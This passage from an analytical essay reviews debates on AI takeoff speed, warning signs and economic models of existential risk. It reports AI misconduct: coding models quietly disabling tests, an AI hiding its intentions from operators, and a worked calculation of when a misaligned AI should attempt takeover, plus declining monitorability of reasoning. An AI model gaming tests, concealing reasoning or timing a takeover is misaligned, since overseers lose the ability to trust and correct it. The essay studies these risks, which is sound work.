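In a later round of comments, Yudkowsky and Christiano gave clearly different forecasts on one question. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, who had given it at least four times the probability that Christiano had. It is only weak evidence about growth, because Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

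### Why he thinks a run-up would not save anyone

Even if Christiano is right about growth and the world gets several years of powerful but not yet lethal AI, Yudkowsky thinks that people would learn the wrong things from those years, because an AI's incentives change abruptly once it can act without being caught. An AI will not act against its operators while it can hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from them, since it would probably be found out, but it will once it is very certain that it can hide everything.

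A simple calculation, which is not Yudkowsky's own, illustrates the point. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's takeover attempt succeeds, *G* what it gains if it succeeds and *L* what it loses if it fails. Trying is worthwhile if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 19 times *G*, the AI waits until its chance of success is above 95 percent. Its abilities could improve smoothly for a decade without it making an attempt, and its first attempt would then probably succeed.

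But the same formula allows for Christiano's early warnings. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it soon has little to lose. If it would lose only a quarter as much from failure as it would gain from success, it should try as soon as its chance of success passes 20 percent, and most such attempts would fail visibly. So whether people get a warning depends on what AI systems want and what they expect to happen to them if they don't try, as well as on how fast their abilities grow. Developers can't yet reliably measure what AI systems want or expect.

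Yudkowsky thinks people would waste the warnings they did get. He expects that before any AI understands enough to plan around its operators, an earlier one will partly understand and avoid some of the things they would object to, and that they will be pleased with it. In a less likely and more dignified version, they recognise the danger, stop, try to align the system and fail, and then somebody else goes ahead. His prediction that somebody else would go ahead is a judgement about institutions, like his comparison with Covid elsewhere in the exchange.

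### One shot, or several

MIRI argues more generally that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence don't arise in systems too weak to do serious harm, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try", with no earlier failures to learn from. MIRI adds that the first systems to attempt something dangerous, such as deceiving their evaluators, tend to be bad at it, and that some observers wrongly conclude from this that such behaviour is no threat.

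Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier objects that this assumes today's AIs are too unlike superintelligence for anyone to learn much from them. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She finds it remarkable that the book barely defends a fast takeoff, since she thinks its conclusion depends on one.

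In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a MIRI researcher replied that the book's conclusion doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement. The AI in the book's fictional scenario was deliberately written so that it can't improve itself much until after it has taken over. The reply also says that MIRI considers current safety work insufficient, though not irrelevant. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, everything engineers know about spacecraft would be relevant to deflecting it, but they might still have time for only one attempt.

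The asteroid example shows that "one shot" combines two things: how many attempts people get and how much they know before the attempt that counts. The reply is right that gradual progress doesn't make a fatal mistake survivable. But Collier can accept that and still ask how much the earlier work improves the odds, since engineers have landed spacecraft successfully on a first attempt. The asteroid example doesn't answer that question.

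In the comments on the reply, Collier withdrew some of her wording about an intelligence explosion but kept her main point. She argued that whether an AI can take over the world depends on the world as well as on the AI, and that there may be a wide range of systems that outperform human experts but still can't defeat everybody else. What people do while such systems exist could change the outcome. She also questioned the book's story about Sable, a fictional AI that discovers overnight that it can escape. If Sable's abilities are new in kind, the story depends on a discontinuity after all. If they are only stronger versions of what earlier models could do, it's unclear why the lessons from those models wouldn't help to contain it. She thinks there is a good argument that humanity *might* be fine because progress is gradual. Although that isn't enough to make anyone feel safe, she thinks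 it undermines the book's claim of near-certainty.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who also reviewed the book in 2025, pointed to the same weakness. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 10 percent and wants people to try many partial remedies at once. He asked how anyone can be so confident that safety work will be insufficient when it may include help from AI roughly as capable as people. MIRI's side had already argued, in its reply to his review, that it's hard to be more than 90 percent confident that everything will go well, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. That is a good reason to worry about the current course, but it doesn't show that failure is nearly certain.

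### What a few years of human-level AI would change

The most detailed argument over whether a run-up would help took place in the comments under *The Problem*, where MIRI's main critic was Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. He argued that superintelligence would arrive in a very different world if AIs about as good as people at software engineering and AI research existed for several years before anything vastly better. AI's importance would be far more obvious to everyone. Researchers could examine misbehaving systems directly, set the rest to work on alignment, and use AIs they can still control for jobs they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. One critic in the thread estimated that a three-year window like this would make a takeover about a third as likely.

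Yudkowsky replied by comparing AI to a dragon raised by a city. The city can learn a good deal while the dragon is small, but those lessons still have to hold when it becomes strong enough to burn the city down. He says it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, or whether there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners.

Shlegeris accepted that some such step is unavoidable but saw no reason to think that people would probably fail it. Things often work in new conditions, as machines built in America usually do in Australia. He argued that the danger depends on two levels of AI ability: the level at which AIs begin to plot against people and the level at which the plot would work. If plotting starts much earlier, researchers can catch it in weak systems and test remedies. If it starts much later, people have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can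 put them to work on the problem. The worst case is that the two levels nearly coincide, but he didn't see why taking over the world should be about as hard as scheming, since plenty of people scheme and none of them could overpower humanity.

Yudkowsky answered that many things would change at once. He imagined two dozen differences between AIs whose failures people can survive and AIs whose failures they can't. In his example, people notice twelve of the differences because they show up early. Six more don't show up early, but somebody thinks of them and tests for them. The other six come as a surprise and make a third of the safety measures fail, which he concluded would be fatal.

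That conclusion depends on how the measures fit together, as another commenter pointed out. Suppose ten measures each have an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises. The chance of success is under 2 percent if all of them have to work, and above 99.99 percent if any one is enough. Some measures are backups for one another, such as several monitors any of which can trigger a shutdown. However, an intelligent adversary would look for a weakness that the safeguards share, so their failures wouldn't be independent. The true figure could be almost anywhere between those extremes, and a longer run-up would help most if people spent it building safeguards that fail for different reasons.

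### Do the lessons and the labour carry over?

The evidence from existing systems is mixed. Collier points to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023. By September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and open hostility of that sort was very rare. *Contra Collier on IABIED* lists later failures, in which chatbots seemed to feed users' delusions and coding models quietly disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Developers had learned to stop one kind of failure, but others that are harder to spot had replaced it. Christiano had raised much the same concern when he described developers patching each fault they could see.

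Yudkowsky took the disabled tests as proof that the methods were already failing, and asked where the worldwide halt was. Shlegeris drew a narrower conclusion. He thought the same methods would probably hold up through another tenfold increase in effective computing power if developers kept working on this kind of cheating until it had largely stopped, and then scaled up slowly. His conclusion assumes a careful developer, and real developers might not wait that long.

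One participant in the discussion under *The Problem* thought there would plausibly be at least six months to a year in which AIs were very helpful for safety work. Yudkowsky doubted that even two extra years would be enough. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) supports a more optimistic view. If AI can do that work, Christiano's hope for AI labour looks more realistic. But an experiment like this paper's can only cover failures that somebody already knows how to produce and measure, and Yudkowsky's argument is about failures nobody has seen.

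Measurement may also be getting harder. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AIs can check it for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's safety overview for its model GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, discusses declining monitorability, meaning that this check is becoming less informative. Sable, in the book, thinks in a form that people can't read. Less informative checks would also weaken automated safety research, because AI researchers need to see a failure to fix it. They would also raise *p*, the chance that an AI gets away with something, even if the AI had become no more capable.

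## Would growth arrive before the danger does?

Fast growth before superintelligence would help people prepare only if it came while they could still change the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued at the end of 2020 that it may well come too late. His argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's claims about regulation or sudden leaps in ability. He thought that even if weaker systems were around for years, world output could still be a poor guide to how close the danger was.

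### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo's argument is about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to lower the risk from AI. He thinks it will probably come before the day a misaligned AI seizes power. It might come when the developer deploys the AI or finishes training it, or years before that if weaker systems have already set things on a bad course. He also expects people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

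Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of progress in AI. Each requires certain capabilities and follows them after a delay. They would arrive together only if the capabilities were closely related and the delays about equally long. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect that, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who does. He thinks the point of no return is more likely to come before growth speeds up, though it could come years after.

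One reason is cost. New capabilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than human workers to take over a large share of the world's jobs, but a single AI that guides a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. That is roughly the combined pay of 6,000 workers earning $60,000 a year. A government could easily afford it, and it would be a tiny fraction of world output.

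Growth also takes longer to organise than a seizure of power such as Cortés's conquest of Mexico, which took two years. Firms have to design and test new products and robots, build factories, and displace competitors that paid off their own factories long ago.

A misaligned AI might not have to conquer anything, because it benefits from waiting as long as it can keep people from listening to its opponents. If the method its developers used to align it was faulty, for example, the AI would only have to help convince officials that the method worked, and many respected people would already be telling them so.

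Kokotajlo lists other dangers that don't require the AI to have aims of its own. A company that dismisses the risk could use its AI to win the public argument. Rival superpowers could hoard their best systems, so that the technology never reaches the market. Persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that nobody can agree on what to do. AI could also help people build weapons that end civilisation. On weapons, he says dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can speed up world growth. That count looks too high, since nine states have nuclear weapons and it's unclear that even a full nuclear war would end humanity.

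He thinks the length of the list matters, because only one of these routes has to come first. Seven independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a 30 percent chance that at least one came first. The routes aren't independent, though, and someone could write a similar list of ways for AI to raise output early. Christiano's estimates covered several of the same possibilities, so the two men disagree more about the probabilities than about what could happen.

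### A run-up on the wrong side of the line

Kokotajlo describes a world that passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but where the growth comes too late to help anyone prepare. A government teams up with a leading technology company, requisitions the country's big computing centres and trains a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so few businesses can use it, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and the point of no return passes quickly. After that, high costs and official restrictions hold the AI back, so world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, as Christiano's test requires.

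In his opposite case, firms need several years to put each new system to work. The public is already alarmed about AI, and there have been failures to learn from. Many projects are competing, and their systems differ. But progress then becomes so fast that growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period at around 30 percent. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, but it comes with most of the benefits people hope to get from a slow one.

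Kokotajlo therefore proposed judging a takeoff by the conditions in the period before the point of no return. These are whether there are smaller failures to learn from, whether the important AIs differ from one another, whether people are worried, whether progress is spread over many projects, and how strange the world has become. He admits that no statistical office could determine whether a takeoff met this definition. When a reader suggested using the share prices of AI companies, which reflect the profits investors expect years from now, he agreed that they would be a significantly better measure than world output.

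### Conquest before industry

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and he thinks other peoples could do little to reverse this. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. The Industrial Revolution had not begun, and growth did not accelerate much until around 1850.

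Christiano disputed the claim that growth before 1700 was ordinary. He pointed out that Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 percent from then until 1820. Even the first rate was very high by earlier standards. At 0.14 percent a year, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, while rough estimates usually put the increase closer to 50-fold. On these figures, the acceleration was well under way before the conquests were complete, though people at the time might not have noticed.

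In Christiano's modern version of the example, American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and an observer feels sure that something has changed only at the end of the second doubling. He would not find that surprising. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported him less than he had thought. The example still shows that a shift in power can be far advanced before growth figures make it obvious, which weakens any plan that relies on growth as a warning.

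Research on earlier technologies somewhat supports Kokotajlo's view. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have summarised evidence that technologies with many uses, such as the steam engine and the computer, may at first reduce output because firms have to reorganise before they can use them well. But according to Kokotajlo, Christiano argued in conversation that AI products will take much less time to develop than past products did, so firms could profit from each system in the months or years before a substantially better one appears. Kokotajlo found this argument useful but did not change his mind.

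### How much warning the growth figures would give

Even when growth comes before the danger, it may not come long before. In the toy model in Christiano's comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI can replace human labour perfectly and AI output triples every year. Let human output be 1 in the year that AI output catches up with it. The rates below are the yearly growth a statistician would see under his assumptions, first with human output constant and then with it growing by 3 percent a year.

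| Period | AI output | Growth in total output, human output constant | Growth in total output, human output rising 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 years before AI catches up | 0.01 to 0.04 | 2% | 6% |
| 3 to 2 years before | 0.04 to 0.11 | 7% | 11% |
| 2 to 1 years before | 0.11 to 0.33 | 20% | 24% |
| Last year before | 0.33 to 1 | 50% | 53% |
| First year after | 1 to 3 | 100% | just over 100% |

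Ordinary human growth lifts the four-year increase in output from 1.98-fold to 2.2-fold, so the takeoff counts as slow. But nine-tenths of the increase due to AI comes in the last two years. A strong recovery from a recession could also produce the first year's 6 percent growth. The first figure too high to explain away is 11 percent, and by the time it was published, AI would be about two years from matching all human output. Two years of warning is useful, but it is much less than "four-year doubling" suggests, and the point of no return could easily fall within it.

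### Tasks that AI cannot do

The toy model adds AI output to human output. Christiano thinks that even modest complementarity, in which people and AI produce more together than separately, would slow takeoff significantly. One likely source of complementarity is that AI may handle short tasks well long before it can do long ones unsupervised. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that this alone would produce a clearly slow takeoff. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity would be negligible in practice.

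An extreme case shows how tasks that AI can't do hold growth back. Suppose every product requires all kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI does a share *a* of that work at almost no cost. The workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks, and output rises to 1/(1 − *a*) times its old level. If AI does a fifth of the work, output rises by 25 percent. Output doubles only if AI does half of all work, no matter how well it does that half.

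An AI could be far better than any person at programming, mathematics and persuasion but useless at everything else. If those tasks make up a tenth of all work, it would add 11 percent to world output in total, or less than 3 percent a year if spread over four years. It might well be dangerous, because it could also break into computer systems and manipulate officials.

Complementarity therefore makes Christiano's forecast more likely to come true, because it delays the first one-year doubling and leaves more time for a four-year doubling to finish first. But it weakens his claim that growth would serve as a warning, because AI can become dangerously capable at a few important skills while the remaining tasks hold the economy back.

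Christiano gave another reason why AI progress might speed up before the economy does. Only a tiny minority of people work on AI research, but nearly all AI systems could. If half of AI labour went into AI research, progress would accelerate noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. If AI labour tripled every year, it would take a little over six years to grow from millions to billions. At the start, it would account for about a thousandth of world output. The acceleration would then shorten the six years, so the period in which growth could serve as a warning might shrink before it began.

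The need for computers and large experiments would slow this down, because their supply grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, also doesn't halve the time a project takes.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy combined many of these forces in one model. It defines takeoff by what AI is able to do. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable, that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them, and that enough computing power exists to run all the copies. Davidson also considered measuring takeoff by growth, for example by the years between 5 percent and 30 percent annual growth.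 He decided against using this as his main measure because AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks kept it from affecting output.

He estimates that AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to a $100 trillion world economy. Roughly half of world output pays for labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. He believes AI at the end point could very probably disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal.

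The model treats progress as growth in "effective compute", the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar, and the dollars a developer spends on its largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take eight years. Accounting more carefully for the limits on human investment raised this to about 12 years. When Davidson let AI help with the research and enlarge the economy that pays for it, the time fell to about five years.

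He then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median run took 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5. After allowing for things the model omits, he personally estimated a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years and a 20 percent chance that it would last more than ten.

AI research gets ahead of the wider economy in this model partly because Davidson assumed its tasks would be somewhat easier to automate. He also expected AI developers to use AI in their own work sooner than other firms would, because they face less regulation and gain directly from faster research. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, he expected it to have automated at least a fifth, and perhaps two-fifths, of the cognitive tasks in AI research. He guessed that this would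 speed up research by a factor of 1.3 in the cautious case and 1.8 in the more aggressive one.

Using AI throughout the economy would take far longer. Davidson guessed that firms would take about ten years to go from using aligned AI for 20 percent of economic tasks to using it for over 95 percent. Resistance from workers and justified caution would slow adoption. If use rose steadily at that pace from the start of his takeoff, AI would be doing about 42 percent of tasks three years later, when it could already do every cognitive task. A misaligned AI could affect the world much faster, because it would force its way past these barriers.

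Davidson estimated a chance of about 15 percent that AI would become able to disempower humanity while adding less than $3 trillion a year to world output. The implied 85 percent chance of a larger effect first only weakly supports Christiano's view, because $3 trillion was 3 percent of world output, or about one ordinary year's growth. AI could easily add more than that and still come nowhere near doubling world output in four years.

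The model's dates are outdated. Its median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, and it started from an AI market worth between $10 billion and $100 billion a year. Davidson noted that if such AI is easier to build than he assumed, takeoff should be faster, because the gap between the two levels is smaller and developers have more room to raise spending quickly. When he lowered the computing requirement by a factor of 100,000, his estimated chance of a takeoff shorter than three years rose from 50 to about 70 percent. His model therefore implies that people who now expect such AI well before 2043 should also expect a shorter takeoff.

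The model cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, the abilities on which Kokotajlo's argument depends. So although it can show that growth would lag behind AI's abilities, it cannot show which dangers would arrive in the meantime.

Davidson has since moved to the research group Forethought, where in 2025 he studied a narrower feedback loop in which AI does all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If *r* were 1.2, each would take about 11 percent less. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden estimated a 60 percent chance that this process would compress more than three years of AI progress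 into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Because the process needs no new factories or customers, it could finish within a year of ordinary economic growth.

### A lead within a gradual takeoff

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff might not keep rivals close together. He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial age could have conquered the world, since the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should matter as much. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so a company that kept its discoveries secret and lived on its investors' money for a few years might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

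Christiano answered that a company that refuses to sell its technology earns less, buys less computing power and falls behind rivals that sell theirs and reinvest. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later called his original argument wrong for a different reason, which he thought his critics had missed. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

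If everyone worked ten times faster, rivals would need less than four months to rediscover a stock of secret ideas that would take them three years at today's pace. Yet by Kokotajlo's own reasoning, the leader would still need a three-year lead at that faster pace. He compares the leader and its rival to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each relies on its own engine, the car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. A strong wind behind both cars represents research that everybody can use. If the wind supplies nine-tenths of the acceleration, the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

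This correction supports Christiano as long as most progress is public. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He added that a company would not have to defeat the American government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and political campaigns. Christiano had agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily.

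Automated research could increase the share of a laboratory's progress that comes from its own work, if its AI systems do most of its research and it keeps the results to itself. Spies and departing employees might spread those results no faster than they do now, even though the research had sped up. Kokotajlo thought this would make a decisive lead more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the effect he had overlooked.

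### What the figures show in autumn 2026

Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Christiano about growth comes from their different views of when advanced AI will arrive. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said he still expected takeoff to be fast by Christiano's definition. He thinks world output will double in a year or less once superintelligence exists, so a slow takeoff would require weaker systems to be widely deployed for long enough to double the economy first. He thinks superintelligence is too near for that. Christiano finds it easy to imagine AI adding trillions of dollars to output well before superintelligence, and he has said that people who find it hard are mainly those who can't picture transformative AI arriving in the 2030s instead of the 2020s.

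World output growth shows no sign yet of speeding up. The IMF projects ordinary growth for 2026 and 2027, which also fits Yudkowsky's forecast of flat growth until the end. If the IMF is right, output would have to grow by 37 percent in both 2028 and 2029 to double over the four years from 2026 to 2029. A four-year doubling is therefore unlikely to come before superintelligence if superintelligence arrives before 2030.

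Part of today's growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Constructing a data centre adds to output even if the systems inside it never make anyone more productive. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion a year earlier. The increase is about 0.3 percent of a world economy of somewhat over $100 trillion, or around a tenth of one year's growth, though not all of it is for AI.

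The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, measured by the same Census question. At that rate, 95 percent of firms would be using AI in about 12 years, though adoption rarely follows a straight line. A firm that uses AI for one task counts the same as one that uses it for everything, so the 22 percent figure overstates how close the economy is to Davidson's starting point.

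AI research is changing much faster, at least at one developer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" here means work under human supervision, so the figure falls short of Davidson's standard of automation. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Even if that 26 percent were fully automated, Davidson's estimates imply that research would go perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, a notable gain but not an explosion.

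So far the figures support Kokotajlo and Davidson's expectation that AI would change AI research before it changed the economy. They give less support to Kokotajlo's further claim that the point of no return will come before growth speeds up, because nobody has a way to measure how near that point is. Christiano's toy model also predicts ordinary growth at this stage. If AI output triples each year and human output grows by 3 percent, the whole economy grows by only 3.3 percent in the year that ends five years before AI output catches up with human output.

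Christiano has proposed looking at revenue instead, because it should move earlier. He expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. He took the opposing view, that takeoff will be fast, to allow annual revenue to peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before then, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps. On that view, revenue had a one-in-three chance of passing the first four steps to reach $100 billion, so reaching it should move the odds threefold in his favour. Reuters and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that annualised revenues were over $65 billion at Anthropic and over $40 billion at OpenAI, which together exceed $100 billion.

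The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much revenue today's language models will earn, because he expects the dangerous systems to be of a different kind. He compared Christiano's method to testing the conservation of energy by whether it predicts how fast tritium decays. Christiano replied that anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff is also forecasting that other AI systems won't transform the world first, and that revenue is evidence about that. Christiano is right about the logic, but the threefold shift depends on his choice of range and of equal steps. Someone who always expected language models to become a large ordinary industry also has less reason to change their view. Revenue would still have to grow another hundredfold to reach $10 trillion. If it tripled every year, that would take a little over four years, and Kokotajlo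 doubts there is that much time.

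## Do richer societies run less existential risk? The economic models

Even if growth came early enough to matter, it would make people safer only if they spent some of the new wealth on safety. Economists have a reason to expect they would. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption benefits them less, and an extra year of life is worth more because they can live it better. A rich society should therefore give up more consumption than a poor one to stay alive.

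In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones quantifies this for the United States. He takes average consumption to be about $40,000 a year and a year of life to be worth about $250,000, or six times as much. How that ratio changes with wealth depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three-quarters if γ is 2. The same doubling raises the value of a year of life from 6 to only 6.7 times annual consumption if γ is 1, but to 13 times if γ is 2. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the result as a "pivot to safety", in which an increasingly wealthy society accepts slower growth for better odds of survival.

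### State risk and transition risk

State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Transition risk comes from the change itself, however long it takes. *State vs. step risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry that traces the distinction to Bostrom, uses asteroids as an example of state risk, since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Moving quickly reduces state risk, but it doesn't reduce transition risk and may increase it.

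Suppose a society has to cross a dangerous stage with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. It has a 95 percent chance of surviving if the crossing takes five years and an 82 percent chance if it takes 20. If the only danger is instead a fixed 10 percent risk from the passage itself, it has a 90 percent chance at any speed. The table combines the two risks. Its last column assumes that a faster passage is more dangerous, with a passage risk of 10 percent for a 20-year crossing, 19 percent for a ten-year one and 34 percent for a five-year one.

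| Length of crossing | Survival with the 1% yearly risk alone | With a fixed 10% passage risk added | With a passage risk that rises with haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 82% | 74% | 74% |
| 15 years | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 years | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 5 years | 95% | 86% | 62% |
| 2 years | 98% | 88% | 34% |

In the last column, the safest crossing takes about 15 years. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, the safest crossing would take about 46 years, because hurrying would help much less.

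A run-up to superintelligence carries some state risk in every year that many people have powerful AI, and building superintelligence at the end carries transition risk. Suppose the transition risk would be 10 percent without a run-up. Six years of run-up at 1 percent a year would add about 6 percent in state risk. The run-up would then lower the total risk only if what people learned and built in those years cut the transition risk below 4.4 percent.

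### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the fullest argument that growth lowers total risk. They begin by assuming that nobody acts to reduce the danger, so the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, depends only on the level of technology. The larger the area under the graph of the hazard rate over time, the lower the chance of surviving forever, which is zero if the area is infinite. Faster progress shrinks this area because society passes through the same levels of technology in less time.

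In this model, stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. The two economists imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

None of this explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert, without much defence, that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model offers a defence. A planner decides what fraction *x* of potential output *A* people will consume. The planner gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky products or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate δ is

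δ = δ̄ × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

where δ̄ is a constant. New technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same (α > 0), and safety efforts have diminishing returns (β > 1). They also assume that β is greater than α, which means a society can lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Without that assumption, only a collapse in consumption could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

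At first people are poor, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later, the future becomes valuable enough, and extra consumption unimportant enough, that the planner starts to make that sacrifice. Consumption keeps growing, though more slowly than technology, and the hazard eventually falls towards zero if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

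Civilisation has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is greater than 1. The planner balances the benefit of consuming 1 percent more against the damage from a 1 percent higher hazard, which is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilisation. If γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of civilisation levels off because even unlimited consumption brings only limited well-being. The hazard rate therefore has to fall with the benefit, and it falls fast enough to keep the total risk finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly and the total risk grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero. Standard macroeconomic estimates put γ above 1, which favours the hopeful case.

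Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2 and technology growing by 2 percent a year, starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year and keeps rising for about another 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent.

With these values, a doubling of technology before the turning point doubles the hazard rate. After the turning point, each doubling lowers the rate, by only about 13 percent in the long run and somewhat more at first. A run-up that doubled output in four years could therefore make each year much more dangerous or slightly less dangerous, depending on how close people already were to making sacrifices for safety.

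### When faster growth helps

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth lowers cumulative risk even while it raises the yearly risk, because society spends less time at each level of technology. Expecting faster growth also lowers risk, because a more valuable future justifies more protection now. But the gain can be small. They calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival from 65 percent to about 65.7 percent. On these figures, the leap would reduce the overall chance of survival if it carried a one-off existential risk of more than about 1.1 percent.

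They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology, and divide the danger from technology by (1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If the danger before safety measures grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the chance of surviving for ever is about 14 percent. If technology speeds up so that the exponent is 1.5, the chance is zero. Acceleration helped in the main model because safety policy responded to technology, which it doesn't do in this example.

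For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If society moves twice as fast, the transition takes half as long, but the yearly hazard is multiplied by 2 to the power ζ. With policy fixed, doubling the speed leaves the cumulative risk unchanged when ζ is 1 and doubles it when ζ is 2. If a planner is already spending on safety, faster progress can be worthwhile even at some values of ζ above 1, because some precautions, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula exaggerates this effect, since other precautions, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory.

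In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. There can then be a safest growth rate, beyond which faster growth raises total risk, as in the last column of the table above. That rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

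### How much risk Jones's models would accept

Jones calculated how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth from AI. In his first model, using AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of killing everyone. He says these risk figures are "completely made up". The growth is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. Starting from today's ratio of six, people with a γ of 1 should run the AI for 40 years, which would increase their consumption 55-fold and carry a one in three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they shouldn't start in either case.

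In his second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting for three different rewards.

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% yearly growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

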